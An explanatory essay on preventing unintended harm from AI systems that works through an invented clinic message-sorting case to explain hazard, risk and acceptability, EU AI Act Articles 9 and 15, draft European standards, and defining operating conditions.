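# Preventing unintended harm in AI system design: from stated safety requirements to operational risk assessment

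## The requirement and the terms needed to assess it

Preventing unintended harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a branch of safety engineering. Its practitioners try to find out how a system could unintentionally hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious that harm would be, and then change the system or the way people use it. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work on machinery and medical devices. Engineers in those fields do not promise that a product will never injure anyone, because almost no complex product is that safe. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) likewise defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Anyone applying that definition has to measure a risk and decide how much of it is unacceptable.

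Guidelines tend to state the aim more loosely. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under technical robustness and safety, the group asked for systems that reliably behave as intended "while minimising unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm". It then extended the requirement to changes in the operating environment and to other agents, human or artificial, that might interact with the system as adversaries. PANELFIT's guide to data protection reprints this extension in *Technical robustness and safety*. EU legislators referred to the guidelines as non-binding ethical principles in *Recital 27* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

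An invented case, with invented figures, shows what the sentence requires of a developer. A group of clinics uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages. The assistant passes urgent messages to a nurse and leaves the others in a routine queue. The clinics receive 1,000,000 messages a year, of which 5,000 are urgent. One in 20 missed urgent messages leads to serious harm. Nurses who sort the messages by hand miss 1% of the urgent ones.

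### Unintentional, unexpected and unacceptable harm

Unintentional (or unintended) harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user sought. Habli treats such harm as an accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. An accident can happen without any malfunction. Habli uses the word "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the specification engineers build it from. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to reproduce the nurses' past sorting. If it did so perfectly, it would also miss the cases they missed, so it would meet its specification and some patients would still come to harm. Work on unintended harm therefore starts by comparing the system's behaviour with what the clinics wanted, then moves on to how often the two differ and with what result.

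However, intention is a poor basis for deciding what to assess. Someone who floods the clinics with false emergencies intends harm, but the expert group still wanted systems to withstand adversaries. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) similarly covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the provider's stated purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It notes that such misuse can be intentional.

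Harm is unexpected if the developer had not identified that kind of harm, or the way it came about, before it happened. For example, patients might notice that messages containing the word "chest" get a faster answer and start adding the word to prescription requests. The urgent queue would fill up, and a patient with real chest pain would wait behind people who need prescriptions. The developer would have known that delay was dangerous but not foreseen this cause of it.

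Whether a harm counts as unexpected depends on how hard the developer looked for it. If two companies sold identical assistants, more of the harm would count as unexpected for the company that had searched less carefully. Listing a harm makes it expected but no less likely. Published lists can help developers search, though they include only risks that somebody has already thought of. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIT FutureTech, a research group, has collected 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. According to a note in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, a provider has not necessarily identified a system's risks before putting it on the market. Nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has imagined, but an assessor can judge before release how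 thorough the search was and how soon the clinics using the system would notice a new harm.

Harm is unacceptable when it exceeds a limit, which has little to do with whether anyone intended it. A surgeon intends the physical harm of an incision, but Habli points out that the expected benefit may justify it. An accident that nobody intended can be intolerable. The 2019 sentence also uses two different verbs, minimise and prevent. A developer can keep minimising harm indefinitely, since there is nearly always another error to remove, but preventing unacceptable harm requires a limit on how much harm is acceptable.

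The expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire developers can use to check their own systems, no longer draws that line. It keeps the minimising of unintentional and unexpected harm but continues with "as well as preventing it where possible". This replaces a limit based on how much harm people are prepared to bear with one based on what engineering can achieve. If the best assistant anyone could build missed a fifth of all urgent messages, its developer could claim to satisfy the 2020 wording, unless "possible" includes not deploying the assistant. Under the 2019 wording, the developer would still have to show that this miss rate was acceptable.

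### Hazard, risk and acceptability

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. If the assistant is prone to mistake some urgent messages for routine ones, that tendency is a hazard even before any patient writes in.

*Harm* means injury or damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. *AI Risk Management* counts damage to property or the environment only when it can lead to injury or to interference with someone's rights. Interference with rights counts as harm even if the person suffers no disadvantage and doesn't know about it. If a contractor read the clinics' messages without permission, the patients would have suffered harm under the draft even if their health was unaffected.

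*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The word has another established meaning, which causes much confusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international documents. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. A clinic manager working from ISO 31000 might worry about a lawsuit or the supplier going bankrupt, and could manage both very well while patients were still being hurt. The draft standard prEN 18228 follows the safety definition and excludes risks to the organisation from its scope.

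"Combined" is deliberately vague. Habli describes risk as the product of likelihood and severity, which is convenient but treats some large number of small injuries as equal to one death. The European committee kept the looser word and added that severity need not be a number, so it can be a grade such as "minor" or "serious". Habli also doubts that risk is an objective quantity, because it depends heavily on things that are hard to quantify, such as how people will really use a tool. For example, the clinics' one in 20 is given in the invented case, but a real developer would have to estimate it from patients' records, with an error of unknown size.

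*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the developer has taken measures to reduce it, and an *acceptability criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, for judging whether that risk is acceptable. prEN 18228 has one process for setting criteria for residual risk and a separate one for the overall residual risk of the system. The separation makes sense because risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total.

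The committee describes acceptable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context on the current values of society. This leaves open who decides what society accepts. Habli asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Habli also warns against using clinicians' past performance as the main benchmark for clinical AI, since it may not suit new or unforeseen situations. That warning would apply if the clinics adopted the nurses' 1% miss rate as the criterion without this discussion. An assistant could also miss 1% of urgent messages but miss different ones, such as those from patients writing in a second language, whom the nurses had understood.

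### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers link these terms in a chain. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses the three-step version from ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, in which a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, which leads to harm. The draft standard prEN 18228 adds a *risk scenario* between the hazard and the hazardous situation, which is the course of events by which the hazard comes to threaten somebody.

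The hazard in the clinics is that the assistant can sort an urgent message as routine. In one risk scenario, a patient asks for a repeat prescription on a Friday evening and mentions in the last line that her left arm has been numb since lunch. The assistant files the message as a prescription request, and nobody opens the routine queue until Monday.

The patient is now in a *hazardous situation*, which the committee defines as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. With a machine, exposure can mean having a hand near a hot surface. The robot paper extends the idea to any condition of space, time or cause that brings a person within the hazard's reach. For a message sorter, the relevant conditions are time and cause. The patient may be having a stroke, no clinician has read her message, and she has not called an ambulance because she thinks the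 clinic knows. If she is left with a lasting disability, the disability is the harm.

One hazard can feed many scenarios: a photograph the assistant cannot interpret, a message in dialect, a parent writing about a child from the parent's own account. Any of them can also stop short of harm. A nurse might look through the routine queue on Saturday, or the patient's husband might drive her to hospital. The European committee allows for this in a note to its definition of risk, where the probability of harm includes both exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In a simple case like this one, the probability splits into two factors:

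probability of harm = probability that the hazardous situation arises × probability that harm follows once it has arisen

The one-in-20 figure belongs to the second factor. The rate at which the assistant misses urgent messages belongs to the first, and it is unknown until someone tests the assistant. A developer who reports only an error rate leaves out the second factor.

The chain also shows why this kind of harm is easy to overlook. When the assistant misses a message, a nurse does not get information she should have received, but no alarm sounds and no part fails. CEN's draft on logging covers such cases by counting an expected change that does not occur as an "event". A log of only what the assistant passed on would be of little use to anyone investigating what happened to the patient that weekend.

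Habli considers this sort of analysis feasible though challenging for a system with one narrow job. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer often avoids stating a purpose from which to derive hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to the most capable AI systems, finds that it is still unclear which hazardous events their developers should identify. The clinics have an easier problem, even if their assistant runs on a general-purpose model, because they know what they want it for.

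### The steps of risk management

The usual order of work is much the same across industries. Ziosi and colleagues group it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring running alongside. Splitting the planning stage in two gives seven steps:

1. **Scope.** The developer states what the system is for, who will use it and in what conditions, and where the system ends. The clinics have to settle whether they are assessing the software alone or the software together with the nurse and her queue.
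2. **Criteria.** The developer decides how to measure risk and how much of it will be acceptable.
3. **Identification.** The developer looks for hazards and for the scenarios that lead from them to harm.
4. **Analysis.** For each harm, the developer estimates probability and severity.
5. **Evaluation.** The developer compares the estimates with the criteria and either accepts a risk or decides to reduce it.
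6. **Reduction.** The developer changes the design or the conditions of use, then estimates what remains. If the residual risk is still too high, the work goes back a step or more.
7. **Monitoring.** The developer and the clinics watch the system in use and feed what they learn into the earlier steps.

Documents define these terms differently. In prEN 18228, "risk analysis" covers identification as well as estimation, so two people who say they have finished the analysis may have done different amounts of work. Documents also differ on when to set the criteria for acceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* mentions setting an acceptable level of risk only after assessing, controlling and monitoring, though it describes the process as iterative. prEN 18228 puts the criteria before the analysis, which seems safer because a developer who already knows that the assistant misses 2% of urgent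 messages will find it easy to believe that 2% is acceptable.

The 2019 sentence names only an outcome. An assessment also needs a scope, a list of hazards, a measure and a limit, and later European texts have left much of that work to the developer. In *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, the expert group asks developers whether they have defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use, but offers none of its own. Article 9 of the AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for high-risk systems, yet *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in anything from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for risk acceptability but specifies no acceptable levels. If the clinics told a developer only to minimise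 unintentional and unexpected harm, the developer would not know whether an overloaded nurse is part of the system, whether to count missed messages or injured patients, or how low the count must be before releasing the assistant.

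## What developers are required to do

The EU's AI Act makes part of the 2019 aim a legal duty, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Article 6(2) adds systems whose uses are listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

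The developer of the clinics' assistant would first have to work out whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples. As Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the guidelines deal only with classification, and guidance on what providers must then do was to follow.

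The answer depends partly on how the developer describes the product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law), AI meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency has no "safety function". The developer might therefore market the assistant as a way to save nurses time, but it could still count as a safety component, because the amended definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health.

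### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose the assistant does count as high-risk. Article 9, in the text adopted in 2024, contains the duty to manage its risks. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to set up a risk management system, document it and maintain it. Paragraph 2 describes a process that continues throughout the system's life, in which the provider must:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
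- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light in data collected after the system goes on the market;
- (d) adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in step (a).

The drafting is untidy because step (d) refers back only to step (a), which concerns the intended purpose. A provider could therefore argue that it must estimate the risks of misuse but need not address them. That argument is hard to sustain, since paragraph 5 requires providers to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2.

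Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, the assistant's developer can't hire more nurses for the clinics, but it can tell the clinics how quickly somebody has to read the urgent queue. Taken literally, the paragraph would exclude a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, although that risk might be the best reason not to release the system. It probably excludes fewer risks than it seems to, because a provider can nearly always reduce a risk a little by warning people about it.

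Under paragraph 4, providers must consider how their measures affect one another. If the developer makes the assistant more likely to label a message urgent, it will miss fewer emergencies, but the nurse's queue will grow and everyone in it will wait longer.

Paragraph 5 of Article 9 requires measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment. Since Article 16 makes providers responsible for compliance, the provider has to judge first, and an authority may later disagree. Article 9 sets no level of acceptable risk, but it does prescribe an order for the measures, with design changes before warnings and training.

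Paragraphs 6 to 8 require providers to test a high-risk system to find the best measures and to check that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. They can test at any suitable point in development, and can do so in real-world conditions, but they must test before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so the developer has to choose both before it sees the results. A metric for the assistant could be the share of urgent messages it misses. The threshold could be the largest tolerable share, together with how sure the developer must be that the true share is no larger.

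Passing such a test would not show that the residual risk is acceptable, because a miss rate does not measure how often missed patients are harmed or how badly. Article 9 does not describe how to estimate the residual risk from a miss rate.

Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets companies that already manage risk under other EU laws, such as medical device makers, combine the two risk management processes.

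### Foreseeable risks and unexpected harm

Under the 2019 guideline, developers were asked to minimise unexpected harm without qualification, whereas Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems and covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. More importantly, before releasing a system, a provider only has to look for risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable.

How much this leaves out depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares it to the test courts use for negligence, under which a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable provider should have predicted it, given current knowledge of human behaviour and of the place where the system will be used. On this reading, a developer who never searched for hazards may have broken the law even if they didn't predict the injury. "Known" needs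 a similar interpretation, or providers could reduce their duties by not reading incident reports.

So the law covers some unexpected harm. The developer might not expect patients to add "chest" to prescription requests, but a regulator could well call this foreseeable, because people commonly exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner. The developer would have a better defence if a phone maker changed its autocorrect so that the name of a heart drug turned into an ordinary word, and the assistant stopped recognising messages about the drug. Article 9 probably wouldn't require the developer to discover that before release. Step (c) would apply once the problem showed up in data from the clinics, by which time a patient might already have been hurt.

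The texts differ in this way because the guideline was voluntary and could include any recommendation, while a provider who breaks the Act faces penalties. It would be hard to justify penalising someone for failing to predict what no reasonable person could have predicted. But an assessor should not take compliance with Article 9 as evidence that the developer has dealt with unexpected harm in general.

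Misuse raises a similar question about how far ahead a provider must look. Teichmann gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic system. At the clinics, nurses might stop checking the routine queue after finding nothing urgent there for a few months, even if the instructions told them to check it daily. The developer would have to consider this and at least warn the clinics, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. Another recital says that providers should not have to give the AI specific additional training to deal with such misuse. In Teichmann's view this is a pragmatic limit, since retraining a model for every possible misuse could be endless.

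Article 15 fills part of the gap in Article 9. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck trace this requirement to the 2019 sentence on unintentional and unexpected harm in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They read robustness, in Article 15(4), as protection against unintentional errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), concerns outsiders who deliberately exploit the system's weaknesses. Neither provision depends on whether the provider foresaw the particular error or attack.

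The division between the two is not always clear. Patients who write "chest" to jump the queue act on purpose, so their behaviour is not an ordinary error. But the clinics invited them to send messages, so they aren't unauthorised outsiders either. Nolte and colleagues find a related conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity as covering both deliberate and accidental threats.

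They also identify several terms that are unclear to providers. The AI Act does not define "robustness", "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, and Article 15 does not explain how accuracy should figure in measuring robustness. Another difficulty is that machine learning researchers mostly study models, while the Act regulates whole systems. The model in the assistant might be robust enough to recognise a stroke from almost any description, but if the surrounding software cuts off long messages, the model would not receive a patient's mention of her numb arm in the last line.

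Only *Recital 75*, an explanatory paragraph, explicitly mentions "unexpected situations", which it adds to the errors, faults and inconsistencies that high-risk systems should withstand. Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that they have carried great authority in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Recital 75 suggests fail-safe plans, under which a system safely interrupts its own operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

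A fail-safe can protect people from an event that nobody predicted, as long as the system can detect that the event is unusual. For instance, the assistant could forward any message in a language its developer had not tested to a nurse. It would still miss the autocorrect problem, because those messages would look ordinary.

### The dispute over "acceptable" and "feasible"

The wording of Article 9 changed a good deal between the Commission's proposal and the final Act. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) analysed the competing drafts during negotiations. Comparing these drafts with the Act shows which of Parliament's ideas were kept.

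| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| How far design must reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | not in Article 9 | included | not in Article 9 |
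| Consulting experts and outside stakeholders | not in Article 9 | "when relevant" | not in Article 9 |

The Commission took the phrase "as far as possible" from EU law on medical devices, where it had already caused problems. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so the strict rule encouraged companies to hide that they were still weighing costs against safety.

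"As far as technically feasible" can cause the same trouble if read literally. The assistant's developer could eliminate missed emergencies by having the assistant send every message to a nurse. This is technically feasible, but it would make the assistant useless to the clinics. Medical device law avoids this result by defining "as far as possible" to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, ISO's guidance says that a manufacturer need not reduce an electrosurgical unit's power so far that the unit no longer works. Article 9 has no such definition.

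Teichmann reads a cost limit into the Act. He applies a principle from safety engineering called "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule is sensible, and parts of Article 9 support it. Paragraph 3 covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate, and paragraph 4 refers to an "appropriate balance". But the Commission rejected this principle for medical devices, and the negotiators left Parliament's word "reasonably" out of the test for residual risk. A cautious provider can't assume that cost is a defence until a court rules that it is.

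Even if the meaning of "feasible" were settled, that would not determine which risks are acceptable, because a provider could do everything feasible and still have a system whose benefits don't justify its risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make this point about medical devices, where the manufacturer must show both that it has reduced the risks far enough and that the remaining risks are acceptable given the benefits.

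Legislators have good reasons to leave these words open. The same article has to cover message sorters, exam graders and credit scoring, and no single figure would suit them all. Some of the harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, are hard to express as figures. Open wording also lets the standard rise without new legislation. Teichmann argues that if better techniques nearly eliminate a certain bias in a few years, a provider whose system still has it could no longer call it an acceptable residual risk. Courts have long used similar terms. In negligence cases in common law countries, they consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions, and how much the precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness, but they rarely put numbers on any of these.

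Some critics worry about the burden on companies, because AI developers can always add another safeguard and vague wording leaves them unsure when they have done enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

Others worry that companies will judge acceptable risk in their own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino support a test of reasonableness but take this objection seriously. Deciding how much risk patients should bear is a political judgment that even judges find difficult, and the Act expects it from a company that saves money by being less careful. Courts usually consider the question after an injury, when the facts are clearer, whereas a provider has to answer it before anyone has used the system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would resolve uncertainty in favour of safety and involve regulators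 and affected people in the decision. That involvement matters more here, because Article 9 as adopted leaves the initial judgment to the provider and no longer mentions outside stakeholders.

### What the standards add

Technical standards help providers interpret these words. Under the EU's usual approach to product safety, a law states essential requirements and standards bodies write the technical detail. When the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal*, providers who follow the standard gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who does not follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

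In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a standard for quality management systems that supports Article 17 of the Act and covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over the system's lifecycle. A company can manage all of these well and still lack a defensible limit on how many patients its product may injure. The standard also creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the *Official Journal*, which is a separate step from publication by CEN and CENELEC.

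The standard meant for Article 9 is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, which went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. According to its cover, it is a draft and may change without notice. Its requirements cover the whole process, from identifying hazards to monitoring after sale, and its annexes give examples of hazards and guidance on fundamental rights.

The draft requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable levels, so a developer must follow its procedure to set their own limit on how many urgent messages the assistant may miss. The draft defines "objective evidence" as data that support the existence or truth of something, and one annex concerns the evidence behind acceptability criteria. The procedure therefore has some value, because a developer would presumably have to show an assessor more than their own confidence that the limit was low enough. But two companies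 could follow the same procedure for the same kind of product and arrive at different limits.

This may be unavoidable in a standard that covers every sector, for the same reason that the Act contains no figures. But the Act relies on standards for detail, and the draft standard leaves the decision to the provider.

The draft also tells providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when deciding whether a system is fit for the market. A note defines this as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had already criticised an almost identical definition in a draft of the Commission's request to the standards bodies. They found it close to circular, because it was unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. They also worried that "good practice" would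 mean whatever large technology companies did. They noted that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, in order to keep up with OpenAI. If its competitors did the same, the accepted level of risk could rise without anyone considering whether the public should bear it.

Another concern was who writes the standards. Committee members tend to come from the technology industry, and civil society groups often lack the money or formal status to take part. This is still an issue. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the standards organisations' work on AI more transparent. This would let outsiders see how a committee reached its decisions, but it wouldn't by itself give patients a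 say in them.

### When the duties apply

The late standards also delayed the law. The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a later date for AI in regulated products. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Article 6(1). They cited delays to standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. That is fair with regard to the meaning of "acceptable", which the later dates don't clarify. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

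Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This rule is easy to apply to a machine whose design is fixed, but the assistant's developer might retrain its model every month and would have to decide whether that counts as a significant design change.

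The amendments may also change which requirements apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products because other EU laws already give equal or better protection. The European Parliament and Council also removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law. Developers who expect to sell a product in 2028 therefore can't yet be sure which law will contain their duties.

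### General-purpose models and other countries

If the assistant runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company has its own duties under the Act. The European Parliament briefing explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the duties on general-purpose models already apply, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The company behind the model must therefore meet them now, while the developer who uses the model to sort patients' messages may have until 2027 or 2028. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

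Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet these obligations. The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council state that such codes create no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code once the EU has assessed it as adequate. The model provider's compliance also would not show that the assistant is safe for patients, because the provider may not know about the clinics and has no control over how quickly their nurses read the urgent queue.

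The United States has relied more on voluntary guidance. Teichmann contrasts the EU's binding duties with the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in 2023. A company can adopt all, part or none of the framework. An assessor can use it to check whether a developer has been careful, but failing to follow it does not in itself break the law.

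Australia sets stricter requirements for its own government agencies and is more specific about how they should work. *Statement 11*, part of the government's guidance on AI, requires agencies to analyse and assess harms using functional safety standards. These are engineering standards for equipment that has to perform a safety function correctly, such as shutting down a machine when someone reaches into it. Agencies must also build in ways to prevent and detect harm and to intervene when it occurs, including fault monitoring, automatic recovery to a safe state and manual override.

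An agency that bought the clinics' assistant would therefore need a systematic analysis of how the assistant could hurt patients and a way for staff to override it. Declaring the remaining risk acceptable would not be enough. The statement binds agencies, not private developers in general. Neither it nor Article 9 gives a figure for acceptable harm, but only the statement identifies which branch of engineering agencies should turn to for a method.

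## Defining the use and the operating conditions

Every later step of risk management relies on the developer's written description of the scope. Ziosi and colleagues include in this description the intended use, the system's boundaries, its operating conditions, foreseeable misuse and the people the system may affect. The developer of the clinics' assistant needs the description before testing, because collecting suitable test messages requires knowing which patients will write them.

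Vehicle engineers call the operating conditions the *operational design domain*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes its definition from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, where the term means the specific conditions in which the designers intend a system to function.

These conditions can be narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves. Such a car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking, and under normal circumstances it may start only from a parking space or a designated handover area. If the manufacturer's description excludes passengers, the car must not operate with a person or animal inside. The manufacturer must also specify the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to. Testers then place that object behind a curve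 or at the foot of a ramp and check that the car stops. The manufacturer's choice of object therefore limits what the test can show. If the object were the size of a ten-year-old, passing the test would not show that the car stops for a crawling baby.

Speeds and ramps are little help in describing software that reads text. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes five categories for AI in general: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, people's protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. An assessor considers these categories in combination. In one example, the field is health, the part is the training data, and the characteristic is race. The combination describes a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers in patients who aren't white because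 its training data did not represent them properly.

Conditions can also concern permission. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could physically get through a crowded hospital corridor, although hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours.

### The scope of the clinics' assistant

A short description of the assistant might look like this. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

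| Element | Description |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Sort patients' messages into an urgent queue and a routine queue. The assistant does not diagnose, advise or reply. |
| System boundary | The messaging software, the assistant, both queues and the nurses who read them. |
| Users | Patients who write and nurses who read. |
| Other people affected | Children and other people on whose behalf someone writes; patients who contact the clinics by telephone and need the same nurses. |
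| Operating conditions | Typed messages in English from adults about their own health. A nurse opens each urgent message within 30 minutes, day or night, and each routine message by the end of the next working day. Nurses sort all other messages by hand. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Patients use the assistant as an emergency line. Patients add alarming words to get a faster answer. Parents write about a child from their own account. Nurses stop reading messages marked routine. |

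The last row takes the most imagination to fill in, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse systematically. Some of its entries arise because the product works well. If nurses usually open urgent messages within half an hour, a patient with chest pain may think a message is enough and not call an ambulance. The assistant would then receive more emergencies than the clinics planned for, and each one it missed would be more dangerous.

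Nurses who stop reading the routine queue are relying too heavily on the assistant. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who always work out the treatment independently get less use out of the advice, while doctors who accept it blindly let the system make the decision. The clinics want the assistant because it saves nurses time, so requiring nurses to read everything promptly anyway would remove much of its benefit, and busy staff would be unlikely to comply.

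The clinics' figure of one serious harm for every 20 missed urgent messages applies only if a nurse reads the routine queue the next working day and finds some of the missed patients. If nobody reads the queue, more of those patients will come to harm, even though the software has not changed and would score just as well in a test.

### Estimates outside the described conditions

The assistant's miss rate depends on the description in a similar way. The rate for all urgent messages combines two rates:

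overall miss rate = (share inside the conditions × miss rate inside) + (share outside × miss rate outside)

A test built from the description measures the miss rate only within the described conditions. Suppose that 2% of urgent messages fell outside those conditions without anyone noticing, and that the assistant missed half of them. Those misses alone would add one percentage point to the overall miss rate, which equals the nurses' entire miss rate when they sort by hand. The assistant might instead do well on these messages, but the developer would have no evidence either way.

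Under the rule in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, acting outside the certified conditions invalidates every guarantee that depends on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise concludes that a safety case that assumes one domain can't guarantee safety in another. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

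Someone or something must therefore keep the system within its operating conditions. In an ordinary car, the driver can do this. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a self-driving car has to do it by default, so an assessment must cover how reliably the car stays within its conditions as well as how safely it drives within them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies this to AI agents in banking and insurance. An agent should recognise a request outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or pass it on.

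The assistant could do this fairly easily for a message in Polish, but a message about a child is much harder to catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the term "feature gap" for cases where two inputs differ greatly in meaning but look much the same as data. "Temperature of 38.5 since last night" is usually routine when an adult writes it about themselves, but urgent when a parent writes it about a month-old baby.

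### Open environments and the semantic gap

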